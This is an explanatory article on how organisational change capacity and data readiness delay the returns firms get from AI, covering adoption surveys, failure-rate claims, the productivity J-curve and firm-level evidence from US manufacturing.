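# How organisational change capacity and data readiness delay the value firms get from AI

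## What readiness, adoption and time to value mean

Firms that buy artificial intelligence often wait months or years before it raises their output or cuts their costs, and the wait differs greatly from one firm to the next. One common explanation is that the delay comes from the firm rather than the technology, because some organisations are slow to change how they work and some hold data that an AI system cannot use as it stands. Even if this is right, a firm still needs to estimate how long it will wait, what the wait will cost, and how much better preparation would shorten it.

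*The Enterprise AI Playbook* (Pereira, Graylin and Brynjolfsson, 2026) describes two companies adding AI to customer support. A technology company redesigned its support system and launched the new one in six months. The same kind of project takes years at a major bank, and a financial services executive said it took "multiple years just to even stand one of these things up." A financial technology firm in the same study used an AI coding agent to move millions of lines of old code in weeks. The three Stanford researchers attribute these differences in speed to the organisations, since the AI models were much the same. Their evidence is limited because they interviewed managers about 51 deployments that had all eventually succeeded, and because regulators can delay a bank's project however well prepared its staff and data are.

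*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 7,137 office workers at 66 large firms. A randomly selected half received Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for email, documents and meetings, and could choose whether to use it. The average worker with a licence opened it in 6.3% of weeks at the firm with the lowest use and in 75% of weeks at the firm with the highest. The worker's firm explained about a quarter of the variation in use, more than twice as much as the worker's earlier habits in email, meetings and documents, and over five times as much as the industry. Because the experiment randomised workers and not firms, it cannot establish why the firms differed. Dillon and colleagues suspect training and management practices, which they could not observe. Opening the tool more often also does not necessarily mean that a worker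 produces more.

### The dates that people confuse

Estimates of a lag often disagree because people measure it between different dates. *Purchase* is when the firm signs a contract, and a *pilot* is when a small group tries the system out. *Adoption* comes when staff use the system in their regular work, so buying or testing it does not count. The first *measurable gain* in output, cost or revenue comes later, and the full gain comes some time after that, when use has spread as far as it will. The *run-rate value* is the yearly or monthly gain from that point on. Finance departments often also track *payback*, the date when total gains overtake total costs.

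*Time to value*, the quantity at the centre of this subject, runs from the start of an AI project to the first measurable gain.

Researchers distinguished between deciding to adopt an innovation and using it long before AI. Everett Rogers, who studied how innovations spread, split adoption into five stages: knowledge, persuasion, decision, implementation and confirmation. According to *The Deployment Wall* (2026), a paper that proposes a diagnostic test for company AI projects, Rogers's theory places most failures in the last two stages, after the organisation has decided to adopt.

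Some projects never deliver value. McClure and Gerdau (2026), in *Why AI Readiness Is an Organizational Learning Problem, Not a Technology Purchase*, describe how General Motors used design software to produce a seat bracket 40% lighter and 20% stronger than the old one. The part never entered production because the company's supply chain was set up for stamped steel and could not handle the new shape. A *stall* is a project that a firm abandons or leaves permanently as a pilot. Stalls have no time to value, so an average taken only over finished projects makes the expected wait look shorter than it is.

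England's National Health Service (NHS) shows how much the choice of dates matters. In June 2023 it announced a £21 million fund for AI tools that help read chest scans, according to *Implementation, Experiences, Impact, and Costs of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Diagnostics*. Officials expected contracts by November 2023 and first use of the tools in December. *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* describes how the rollout departed from this plan in three networks of hospital trusts (the bodies that run NHS hospitals). The months in the lower rows of the table are the differences between dates in that paper.

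| | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract signed | March 2024 | May 2024 | September 2024 |
| In clinical use | September–December 2024 | July–December 2024 | January 2025 |
| Months from announcement to first use | 15 | 13 | 19 |
| Months from contract to first use | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Months from contract to last site in use | 9 | 7 | 4 |

Network C is the slowest of the three networks measured from the announcement, but the fastest measured from the contract to the last site. Its 19 months can't all be attributed to unready hospitals, because for 15 of them there was no contract to act on. The dates in the table stop at clinical use, a stage that 43 of 66 trusts had reached by June 2025, two years after the announcement. They don't show whether scans were then read faster or more accurately, which could only be measured later.

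Deciding when to start the clock causes just as much trouble. Pereira and colleagues found that 61% of the successful projects they studied followed at least one failed attempt. A translation company in their sample built its AI recruiting system in about a month, but on its second try. Its time to value is short if measured from the start of the second project and much longer if measured from the start of the first. Either starting point is defensible if the person making the estimate states it and uses the same one for every firm in the comparison.

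### Organisational change capacity and data readiness

*Organisational change capacity* is a firm's ability to alter how work is done. Barr (2026), in *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)*, a framework for putting a money value on a firm's unused AI potential, divides it into the three parts that assessors usually look for:

- **Leadership alignment.** Senior people agree on what the system is for and keep backing it when it causes trouble. Approving the budget is a weak sign of this. Turning up every week to clear obstacles is a better one.
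- **Cultural readiness.** Staff accept the change and will give up old routines for it. Pereira and colleagues heard of doctors so worn out by paperwork that they took up AI note-taking tools before their hospitals had approved them. Those doctors were ready, and the hospitals' procurement was not.
- **Record of past change.** The firm has carried through a comparable reorganisation before. This is the easiest part to check, since it concerns what people did and not what they say they will do.

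Management scholars use a related term, *absorptive capacity*, for an organisation's ability to recognise useful outside knowledge, take it in and apply it. Change capacity is narrower and refers to the ability to change the work itself.

*Data readiness* is how well a firm's data can support a given AI use. It has four parts, and a firm can be strong in one and weak in another. *Quality* means that the records are accurate. *Completeness* means that the necessary records exist. *Accessibility*, which is often the problem, means that the system can reach the records. A chip manufacturer in the Stanford study had the technical data its engineers needed to diagnose customers' faults, but kept it in five or six repositories belonging to different teams, and allowed 40 hours just to collect it. *Governance* means that somebody is responsible for the data and that there are clear rules about who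 may use it and for what. A large retail bank in the same study could not use cloud-based AI under its old policy, which banned any software outside its own firewall.

That definition refers to "a given AI use" because a company's sales records may be good enough for drafting emails to customers but useless for forecasting demand. An assessor therefore learns little from a single grade for all the data. *Adopt-an-AI-Researcher* (2026), a study of one organisation that worked with academics to choose its AI projects, found more promising uses than the organisation could take on at once, and data readiness rather than demand determined where it could begin.

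A modeller can include either factor in a calculation by giving it a *readiness score* between 0 and 1, where 1 means no obstacle. Barr gives the bank JPMorgan Chase 0.92 for change capacity, partly because some 250,000 employees took up its in-house AI platform within eight months. Zions, a regional bank that runs eleven separate brands, gets 0.55. These scores are Barr's judgements from public documents, and Barr acknowledges that nobody has yet established whether a second scorer would reach the same figures.

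### Complementary investment and productivity

Low readiness delays value because a firm has to do other work before it benefits from AI. This work requires *complementary investment*, the spending on training, process redesign and data that a technology needs. *Position* (2026), which argues that AI adoption does not guarantee higher productivity, lists training, restructuring, policies on use and new goals for staff as examples.

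One of the Stanford cases makes this concrete. A logistics company received more than 100,000 repair invoices a year, by email, fax and telephone, and seven people typed them into its systems. Software to read the invoices was available off the shelf. Before it could work, the company had to cut thousands of redundant invoice templates down to hundreds. Its experts then checked thousands of the system's outputs on top of their normal jobs and explained each mistake. The president held a progress check every week, and two junior IT staff worked alongside the builders from the first day so that the company could run the system itself. All of that was complementary investment. The system went into production after eight weeks, and two people now do the work of seven. (Eight weeks is the time to adoption. The study puts the value at over $1 million but gives no date for it.)

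The same case shows the difference between two measures of productivity. *Labour productivity* is output per worker or per hour. If the number of invoices stayed the same, labour productivity rose from about 14,000 invoices per worker to 50,000. *Total factor productivity*, or TFP, compares output with all measured inputs, including software, computing bills and other equipment. TFP rises by less than labour productivity when a firm replaces workers with something it pays for, so it is the better guide to whether the firm has become more efficient or has only swapped one cost for another.

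Both measures would have looked worse during those first eight weeks, because people spent hours on templates and checking without processing more invoices. Ordinary accounts record those hours as a cost but leave out the better process they create. Economists call the resulting pattern the *productivity J-curve*, in which measured productivity falls after a firm adopts a new technology and later rises above its old level.

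### The ramp and present value

Gains from a new system rarely arrive all at once. In the early months few people use it, and they use it badly. Use then spreads quickly, and growth slows once only the awkward cases remain. The monthly gain therefore follows an S-shaped curve from zero to the run-rate value, called the *ramp*. Its *midpoint* (t50) is the month in which the gain reaches half of the run-rate value. If a system will eventually be worth $1 million a month and its midpoint is month 18, the default in Barr's framework, the firm gains $500,000 in month 18 and probably fairly little in the first year.

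Modellers can express lateness by moving the midpoint. A *delay factor* is the number they multiply the midpoint by to account for low readiness. With a factor of 1.5, the midpoint in this example moves from month 18 to month 27, and the firm still ends up at $1 million a month. A *haircut* is a percentage taken off the value for risk, with the timing unchanged. After a 30% haircut, the midpoint stays at month 18, but the gain levels off at $700,000 a month. The two methods can produce similar totals over five years, but only the delay factor assumes that the firm eventually reaches the full monthly gain.

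A delay makes an AI project worth less even if the firm eventually gets the full gain. *Present value* is what a future sum is worth today, given that money in hand can earn a return. At 10% a year, $1 million that arrives in three years is worth about $751,000 now. To value an AI project, an analyst converts each month's expected gain to its present value, adds these up and subtracts the costs, which lose little in the conversion because most of them come early. A later midpoint lowers the result because the firm has fewer months at the full gain before the analyst's horizon ends, and because the gains it does get come later and so are worth less today.

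### What the estimate is, and who needs it

The estimate has three parts: when the value will arrive, how much the firm loses because it arrives late, and how much of the delay comes from change capacity and data readiness. The third is the hardest to estimate because it depends on how long the same firm would have taken had it been ready, which nobody can observe. The bank that needs years for a support system may have reluctant staff and scattered data, but it also has regulators, and Pereira and colleagues report that compliance rules lengthen projects in financial services whatever the technical readiness.

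Managers need to know when AI will pay off so they can set budgets and decide whether to clean up their data before or after buying the system. They are under some pressure to give an estimate. In a survey by the research firm Gartner, reported in Gibson's *AI is key to growth, but CEOs struggle to demonstrate financial returns* (2026), 44% of chief executives had difficulty showing stakeholders a financial return from AI. Many keep spending despite poor returns, according to a report from the advisory firm Teneo described in Mousicos's *CEOs Will Keep Spending On AI Despite Poor Returns* (2025). Finance chiefs' forecasts depend heavily on which spending they cover. Nearly four in ten expect generative AI to pay off within two years, according to PYMNTS's *Nearly 4 in 10 CFOs See Gen AI Paying Off* (2026), but this refers to targeted projects, and full integration is expected to take longer.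 PYMNTS Intelligence's *The Enterprise AI Payback Curve* gives a payback of five to six years for AI spending at large firms. The two figures need not conflict, because a single project and a company's whole AI programme reach payback at different times.

Barr's framework is partly for private equity teams, which buy companies to resell them, and it assumes they hold each one for five years. A gain that arrives in year six goes to the next owner, and the seller profits only if the buyer is confident enough in that gain to pay more for the company.

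Economists want to know the timing for a different reason. If AI has little visible effect on national productivity, either the technology does little or its gains have not arrived yet. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. Barr cites research that found lags of 20 to 30 years for electrification and other major technologies. If AI follows that pattern, much of its effect will come after the ten years that Acemoglu's estimate covers.

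## Start from how long firms usually take

An estimate of one firm's delay should start with how long similar firms have taken. This is a *base rate*, meaning how often or how quickly something has happened across a group of similar cases, and the estimator can later adjust it for the firm's own staff and data. People who start with the details of their own project usually expect it to finish sooner than similar projects have, a tendency that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called the planning fallacy.

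There is little data on how long firms usually take to gain from AI, though the record for older technologies is longer. Statistical offices regularly count the firms that use AI, but few researchers have followed a group of firms from the start of their projects to the first gain.

### Electric motors and computers

In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David looked to the electrification of factories to explain why computers had done so little for American productivity. Central power stations opened in London and New York in the early 1880s. At the turn of the century, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in US factories, and they took about two more decades to reach half. Manufacturing productivity grew much faster in the 1920s than in the decade before. David estimated that the spread of electric motors statistically accounted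 for about half of the acceleration in total factor productivity.

Much of the delay came from the buildings. In a steam-powered factory, one big engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. Owners whose plants still worked well had little reason to scrap them. Many early buyers of electric motors used them to turn the old shafts, which changed the work very little. The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Owners could then put up lighter, single-storey buildings, arrange the machines in the order of the work, and stop one machine without stopping the rest.

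Those forty years measure how long a technology took to spread through an economy, including the years when power was expensive and owners were waiting for old plants to wear out, so they shouldn't be applied to a single firm. A manufacturer that opened a newly designed factory in 1922 may have had its gains within a year or two. The lags of 20 to 30 years that Barr cites shouldn't be applied to a single firm either.

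Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt came closer to measuring the lag for individual firms in *Computing Productivity* (2003). They compared the growth of each firm's computer stock with the growth of its output and productivity, over one year and over longer intervals, for 527 large US firms from 1987 to 1994. Extra computers raised output by roughly enough to cover their cost over one year, but their contribution was up to five times as large over five to seven years.

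Brynjolfsson and Hitt attributed the difference to the reorganisation and training that went with the computers, which take years and which the calculation did not count as inputs. Measurement errors could produce a similar pattern, because they are large relative to the small changes of a single year and matter less over seven. The researchers judged that these errors could not explain the whole increase.

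On average, the computers covered their cost from the first year, so firms got their first value early. The much larger gain on top of that, the run-rate value, took five to seven years.

### How many firms use AI, and how deeply

Adoption figures show how long firms have had to produce a gain from AI, though they don't measure the lag itself. Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a panel of businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7% said yes in September 2023 and about 10% did by late 2025. The question covered only AI used in "producing goods or services" until November 2025, when the Bureau widened it to any business function and the share jumped to about 18%. A chart in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows use on the wider question rising from 17.3% that month to 24.6% in early October 2026.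 Part of the rise from 3.7% to 24.6% therefore comes from the new wording.

Another break in the survey data is coming, because since 19 October 2026 the form has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI" to comply with an executive order (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). Willison also reports that 40.7% of firms with 250 or more staff were using AI a year after a September 2025 chart appeared to show large firms cutting back. That was up from around 30% in February, and compares with 23.3% of firms with one to four staff. Because large firms use AI more, the share of firms using it understates the share of workers at those firms. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32% when weighted by employment.

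Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, found that 20% of EU firms with ten or more staff used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier.

Figures from payment records are higher, because a firm can buy a tool that few of its staff use. More than half of businesses had paid for an AI product or service by September 2026, according to FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). Payment data come from companies such as Ramp, a corporate card provider whose customers skew towards smaller firms.

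Estimates of AI use in the United Kingdom depend on who is surveyed. The government's second telephone survey reached 3,503 businesses (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026*, 2026). It found that use had doubled from 16% to 32% in a year (Ingham, *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds*, 2026). The Office for National Statistics (ONS) surveys businesses and individuals separately. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed senior executives.

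| Who answered, in the UK | When | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses, by telephone (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade) | January–April 2026 | 32% |
| Businesses with ten or more staff (ONS) | June 2026 | 35% |
| Employees, for work or education (ONS) | May–June 2026 | 55% |
| Senior executives (Yotzov and colleagues) | November 2025–January 2026 | 71% |

Part of the gap arises because the samples differ in firm size. The ONS also points out that low estimates tend to measure direct use by workers or particular functions, while high ones measure whether the firm uses AI anywhere. Employees may use AI tools that their firm doesn't count.

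These shares don't measure how much the firms use AI. The ONS found that only 10% of the businesses using AI described their use as extensive. Between late 2023 and June 2026, the number of users almost tripled, but the average user went from 1.4 types of AI technology to only 1.6.

Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026) measured depth differently in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*. They had a language model read the paragraphs about AI in the annual reports that 510 large US companies filed with the securities regulator from 2016 to 2025, and score each company from 1 (no sign of current use) to 5 (AI at the core of its strategy and finances). The law forbids materially false statements in these reports, which limits exaggeration, though a company can still use AI without writing about it. In 2025, 11% of the companies scored 5 and another 10% scored 4, meaning they used AI in production and expected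 a financial result. In 2022, the two groups together made up 5% of the companies. Technology companies accounted for two-thirds of the two groups.

About 85% of the banks scored 3, and none scored 5. Yu and colleagues label a 3 the pilot stage, but treating the 85% as a count of stalled pilots would be a serious mistake. A 3 means that AI is part of specific products or processes but the company doesn't yet emphasise any financial effect. The payments company Fiserv scored 3 for 2024, although it reported using AI in customer service, analytics and fraud prevention.

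### What firms have gained so far

Yotzov and colleagues put the same questions to executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Across the four countries, 69% of the firms used AI. Yet 89% of executives reported that AI had no effect on labour productivity, defined as sales per employee, over the previous three years, and more than 90% reported no effect on employment.

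Some of that 89% work at firms that don't use AI. But even if every executive who reported an effect worked at a firm that does, they would make up only about one in six of the executives at firms that use AI (11% out of 69%). The other five in six saw no effect on sales per employee.

Whether that counts against the technology depends on how long those firms had been using it. The best evidence is from a year earlier. *AI Adoption Research* (2026), a UK telephone survey for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), carried out its first wave between February and May 2025. Of the firms using language tools, 60% had started within the past year and another 15% were still piloting them. This suggests that most executives were judging less than three years of use. If AI follows the pattern of computers, with a modest return early and a large one after five years or more,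 executives would report very little at this stage. They would report the same if AI were never going to do much, so their answers can't distinguish between the two.

The executives expect a delay. They forecast that AI will raise productivity at their firms by an average of 1.4% over the next three years, and US executives forecast 2.25%. Firms have become good at predicting their own use of AI. In 2023, US businesses expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. In late 2025, just over 20% expected to be using it within six months, and just over 21% were, according to TechInformed's account of a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper. Nobody has yet checked firms' productivity forecasts in the same way, and those are much harder to make.

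The firms in the DSIT survey were more positive. Of the 700 that used AI, 56% said it had raised their employees' overall productivity, although 77% had seen no change in revenue. The wording of the question probably explains most of the difference from the executive survey. DSIT's interviewers asked the person in charge of technology about productivity without specifying a measure, while Yotzov and colleagues tied it to sales. Someone who saves an hour on emails feels more productive, but the hour adds nothing to sales per employee until the firm finds a use for it.

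Effects on staff numbers are just as hard to find. In the Census Bureau's supplement for November 2025 to February 2026, 95.7% of firms reported that AI had not changed their total employment in the previous six months, as Tabarrok notes, and the rest were almost evenly split between increases and cuts.

Surveys of opinion miss small gains, so studies that measure output are more useful. *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Iñaki Aldasoro and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 12,000 European firms and estimates that using AI raised labour productivity by about 4%, with no fall in employment. A gain that small is easy for an executive to miss among the ordinary ups and downs of sales. Simply comparing users with non-users would mislead, because successful firms are more likely to buy AI. The researchers therefore used the adoption rate among similar US firms as a stand-in for each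 European firm's exposure to AI, since a European firm's own success can't influence that rate. The method works only if those US firms resemble the European ones in the ways that matter.

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found much less in Denmark. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), they surveyed about 25,000 workers in 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations that AI chatbots should affect, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Users said they saved about 3% of their working time. Two years after ChatGPT's launch, the records showed no effect on earnings or hours, and the data were precise enough to rule out average effects above 1%. Pay can lag behind productivity, so the result doesn't prove that firms gained nothing.

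Yu and colleagues looked for gains in company accounts. Outside the technology sector, companies at the pilot score had net profit margins 2.7 percentage points lower than companies with no AI, while those at the top score had margins 12.6 points higher. The lower margins at the pilot score resemble the early fall in productivity that other researchers found among US manufacturers, but they are no longer statistically significant after accounting for changes in each sector each year. Only 19 companies outside technology had reached the top score. Yu and colleagues found no link with revenue per employee at any stage, and they describe all these results as correlations.

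### Failed pilots and the 95% claim

In August 2025 news outlets reported that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. The number comes from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), by Aditya Challapally and colleagues at NANDA, an MIT Media Lab project that develops infrastructure for AI agents. In the first half of 2025 they reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences. They reported that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI.

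Their breakdown supports a milder reading. For AI tools built or adapted for a particular task, 60% of organisations had investigated them, 20% had run a pilot, and 5% had one in use with a marked effect on productivity or profit. The other 95% therefore includes the 80% that never ran a pilot. Of the organisations that ran a pilot, a quarter succeeded. General-purpose chatbots did far better, with 50% of organisations piloting them and 40% putting them to use. Challapally and colleagues cautioned that the figures came from interviews, not company accounts, and that organisations might define success differently.

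The period matters even more than the denominator. They measured returns about six months after the pilot. Suppose that every pilot in some group eventually pays, and that the share that has paid by month *t* is 1 / (1 + e^(−(t − 18)/4)). This is an S-shaped curve on which half of the pilots have paid by month 18, and the 4 sets how widely they spread around that date. At month 6 the formula gives 4.7%. An observer at that point would report that 95% of pilots showed no return, and by month 30 about 95% of the same pilots would have paid. A group in which 5% of the pilots pay at once and the rest never do looks identical at month 6. (The curve is invented to make the point, and nobody knows which group the real pilots resemble.)

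The claim is fair evidence that measurable returns within six months were rare in early 2025, but it is very weak evidence about how many projects eventually fail.

Other failure rates need the same care. S&P Global Market Intelligence surveyed about 1,000 companies in North America and Europe and found that 42% had abandoned most of their AI initiatives in 2025, up from 17% a year earlier. The average company had scrapped 46% of its proofs of concept, which are small trials before a full project. People quote both figures as "the failure rate", although the first is a share of companies and the second a share of projects. Gartner's widely repeated figure, that firms would abandon at least 30% of generative AI projects by the end of 2025, was a forecast it made in 2024. People usually attribute the claim that more than 80% of AI projects fail to the research organisation RAND, but its researchers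 were repeating other people's estimates. Their own study consisted of 65 interviews about why projects fail.

Abandoning a pilot isn't always a loss. A firm that runs ten cheap trials and keeps the best two has an 80% failure rate but may still be managing its money well. Most of the successes in the Stanford study of 51 deployments also came after an earlier failure.

### Months to production and to payback

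Few sources give a time in months, and those few measure different periods. DSIT asked firms how long they had considered AI before they deployed it. Gartner surveyed 644 people in the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom in late 2023 about the step from prototype to production. Deloitte asked 1,854 executives in Europe and the Middle East in 2025 how soon a typical AI use gave a satisfactory return. The table shows their answers alongside those from MIT NANDA and PYMNTS Intelligence.

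| From | To | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| First considering AI | Deploying it | About a year, for 71% of users | DSIT |
| Prototype | Production | 8 months on average | Gartner |
| Pilot | Full use | 90 days at the fastest mid-sized firms, nine months or more at large ones | MIT NANDA |
| Investment | Satisfactory return on a typical use | Two to four years for most; under a year for 6% | Deloitte |
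| Investment | Payback on all AI spending at large firms | Five to six years | PYMNTS Intelligence |

The figure of about a year is less reliable than it looks. DSIT asked for an estimate to the nearest year, and the lowest answer in its results is one year, so a firm that considered AI for two months may well be in the same group as one that took fourteen. The times to production leave out projects that never reached production, and in Gartner's survey only 48% reached it. The two payback figures rest on executives' judgement, and an executive who approved a project has some reason to judge it favourably.

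### Choosing a reference group

A *reference group* is the set of past cases that an estimator treats as similar to the firm in question. Depth of use matters most in choosing the group, because a firm that buys chat assistants for its staff is doing something very different from one that rebuilds its claims department around AI, though every official survey counts both as users. Size and sector come next, and then the part of the business. In PYMNTS's *The Enterprise AI Readiness Gap* (2026), 37% of executives reported that advanced AI was fully part of daily work in data and technology, compared with 11% for product and customer experience. The survey covered only 65 executives, so the percentages are rough, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that a project in an IT department is a poor guide to one in customer service.

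Averaging light and intensive users together can badly mislead firms about what to expect from AI. According to ONS figures, about 350 of every 1,000 UK firms with ten or more staff use AI, and about 35 use it extensively. Suppose, for illustration, that those 35 gain 10% in productivity and the other 315 gain 0.5%. The average gain across all users is then about 1.5%. A firm planning to rebuild a department would expect far too little from that figure, and a firm buying a few licences would expect three times what it would get. Combining the groups also distorts estimates of timing. Light users can start within weeks, which shortens the average time to adoption, but their small gains may never show up in the accounts.

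The estimate should be a range, with its dates written beside it. For a large firm building its own system, the table above supports a first measurable gain between about nine months and four years after the pilot begins. The lower end is the time to regular use, since the firm can hardly gain value before then. The upper end comes from Deloitte's two to four years for a satisfactory return, which comes after the first gain. Barr's default midpoint of 18 months falls inside the range, although a midpoint also comes later than the first gain. The chance that the project reaches production at all should be estimated separately, and the surveys suggest it is between a quarter and a half.

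The calculation has to include that chance, because an average over finished projects leaves out those that stalled and those still running. In an invented example of ten projects, four produced a first gain, at months 6, 9, 12 and 18. Firms abandoned two others, which began more than 20 months ago. The last four began 8, 10, 14 and 20 months ago and are still running without a gain. The four successes took about 11 months on average.

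Medical researchers face the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial, and their solution works here. For each month in which a gain occurs, the estimator calculates the share of projects that succeed that month, out of those that have reached it without a gain. Projects still running leave the count once they reach their current age, because their outcome is not yet known, while abandoned projects stay in because they will never produce a gain.

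| Month | Projects still in the count | Gains that month | Share with a gain so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| 9 | 8 | 1 | 21% |
| 12 | 6 | 1 | 34% |
| 18 | 4 | 1 | 51% |

For example, 90% of the projects had no gain before month 9, when one of the eight still in the count succeeded. The share without a gain then falls to 90% × 7/8, or about 79%, so about 21% have one. By this calculation, a new project has an even chance of a gain by month 18, not month 11. Ten projects are too few for much confidence in that estimate. If the first project to succeed, at month 6, had stalled instead, the share with a gain by month 18 would be 39%.

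## Allow for losses before gains

The ten projects in that example earned nothing until their first gain, but real projects usually lose money in the early months because software and complementary investment cost money before they bring any return. Some firms also produce less while staff learn the new way of working. An estimator needs to know how large this early loss is likely to be and how to recognise a project that will never recover from it.

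### Investment missing from the accounts

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) models the early loss for a whole economy. Firms use some of their workers and equipment to make goods and services, and the rest to build intangible assets such as trained staff, new processes and usable data. National statistics, like company accounts, record the cost of building these assets but leave most of the assets out of output, so productivity growth looks lower than it is while firms are building them quickly. Later, the assets help to make goods that the statistics do include, but the statistics don't count the assets as inputs, so productivity growth looks higher than it is.

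Each year, a hypothetical firm's workers and equipment cost $100 million, and it sells $100 million of goods. For two years, it assigns a tenth of those workers and machines to redesigning its processes. The new processes then add $5 million a year to sales.

| $ million a year | Before | Years 1 and 2 | Year 3 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded inputs | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Sales | 100 | 90 | 105 |
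| **Measured productivity** | **1.00** | **0.90** | **1.05** |
| Unrecorded output (building the processes) | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Unrecorded input (using the processes) | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| **True productivity** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **1.00** |

The firm was equally efficient throughout, but its measured productivity fell by 10% and then rose to 5% above its old level. Even with corrected statistics, the firm still sold $20 million less over the two years, and recovering that at $5 million a year will take four more years.

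For a whole economy, the correction works on growth rates. Bounfour, Edamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Productivity J-Curve from an International Perspective*, use a short form of it, which can be rearranged as:

true TFP growth = (1 − θ) × measured TFP growth + θ × (g_I − g_K)

Here θ is the share of intangible investment in total output, once that investment counts as output. The growth rate of intangible investment is g_I, and g_K is the growth rate of ordinary capital such as buildings and machines. Suppose θ is 10%, measured growth is 1%, intangible investment is growing by 20% a year and ordinary capital by 5%. True growth is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 15%, or 2.4%. If intangible investment later stops growing while measured growth reaches 2.5%, true growth is only 1.75%. (This form covers the missing output. Leaving the finished assets out of the inputs inflates the later figure further.)

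The correction depends more on how fast the hidden investment grows than on how large it is. If the hidden investment grows at the same rate as ordinary capital, the second term is zero and the official figure is nearly right, even in a country that invests heavily.

Economists can't observe θ directly, so they infer it from share prices. If an extra dollar of software is associated with more than a dollar of extra market value, they treat the excess as the value of the training and reorganisation that came with the software. Using this approach, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that US total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official level.

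That figure covers the intangible assets that go with all computer hardware and software, so it does not measure the gain from AI, though people sometimes quote it that way. It is a gap in the level of productivity that built up slowly. If growth is understated by half a percentage point a year, the gap takes about 30 years to reach that size. The figure also depends on investors having priced the firms correctly, and a share price can be high because investors are too hopeful or because the firm has few competitors.

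Evidence from outside the United States is much weaker. Bounfour and colleagues applied the method to listed firms in five countries from 2006 to 2020. In the United States, official figures understated TFP growth by up to 1.6 percentage points a year, mostly because of software. The understatement was much smaller in France, Germany and the United Kingdom, and Japan's curve was nearly flat apart from a slight dip in the early 2010s. Where a country's estimate implied negative hidden investment, the researchers replaced it with the five-country average, so the differences between countries partly reflect that choice.

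In an earlier study, *The Decline of Investment-Adjustment Costs in Japan*, three of the same researchers (Miyagawa, Tonogi and Ishikawa, 2021) found that the extra costs accompanying investment fell after 1997. They concluded that Japanese firms had spent too little on the changes that computers required, and so had been slow to benefit from computers. The group's later published study did find J-shaped curves in the industries that used the most information technology, at least twice between the late 1990s and the 2010s. Japan's experience suggests that a firm should not treat a missing dip as good news, because a firm that buys AI and changes nothing else will have no dip and will probably not gain much.

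Fortune (2026) reported Brynjolfsson's estimate that US productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double its average over the past decade. Brynjolfsson took this as a sign that the economy was moving into the later "harvest phase", but acknowledged that one year of data proves little. If the economy is in that phase, the model implies that official figures now overstate productivity growth.

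### What happened at American factories

The best firm-level evidence comes from US manufacturing. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked with the US Census Bureau to measure AI use and link it to official output records. One dataset covers about 28,500 plants in 2021 and comes from a compulsory survey that plant managers usually fill in. The other covers about 55,000 firms, whose performance they compared between 2012 and 2017 and then followed to 2021.

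In the 2021 survey, managers reported whether they used AI in six parts of the business, such as quality control, equipment maintenance and sales forecasting, and whether they used particular technologies, including machine vision and AI-enabled robots. Technologies that a plant was only testing did not count. The researchers added up the answers into an index and expressed differences in *standard deviations*, a measure of how widely plants vary. About 23% of plants used AI.

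The table shows how much lower productivity was for each extra standard deviation of AI use, estimated in three ways.

| Comparison | Who it covers | Productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Plants with more AI against similar plants with less | 28,500 plants in 2021 | 1.33% lower |
| The same firms before and after adoption | 55,000 firms, 2012 and 2017 | About 2% lower |
| Plants whose AI use depended on having expertise (instrumental variable) | About 3% of plants in 2021 | About 44% lower |

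The 1.33% loss appeared only after the researchers adjusted for each plant's size, industry, other technology, management and equipment. Without these adjustments, plants with more AI looked more productive, because large and well-equipped plants buy more of it. The before-and-after comparison assumes that no firm used AI in 2012, which is probably close to the truth.

The 44% estimate allows for the possibility that well-run plants are more likely to adopt AI, which would hide some of the harm. McElheran and colleagues dealt with this problem as Aldasoro and colleagues did for European firms, by using an *instrumental variable*, something that affects AI use but has no other connection with productivity. They used managers' answers about what had prevented or delayed their use of AI. About 12% named a lack of AI expertise. The other plants used slightly more AI, by 0.083 of a standard deviation,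 and their labour productivity was about 6% lower.

The method attributes the whole 6% to that small difference in AI use. Scaling it up to a full standard deviation multiplies it by about twelve, which gives a fall in labour productivity of more than half. The same calculation for total factor productivity gives the 44%. That estimate is imprecise because the multiplier is so large, and its standard error implies a 95% range from about 13% to 65%.

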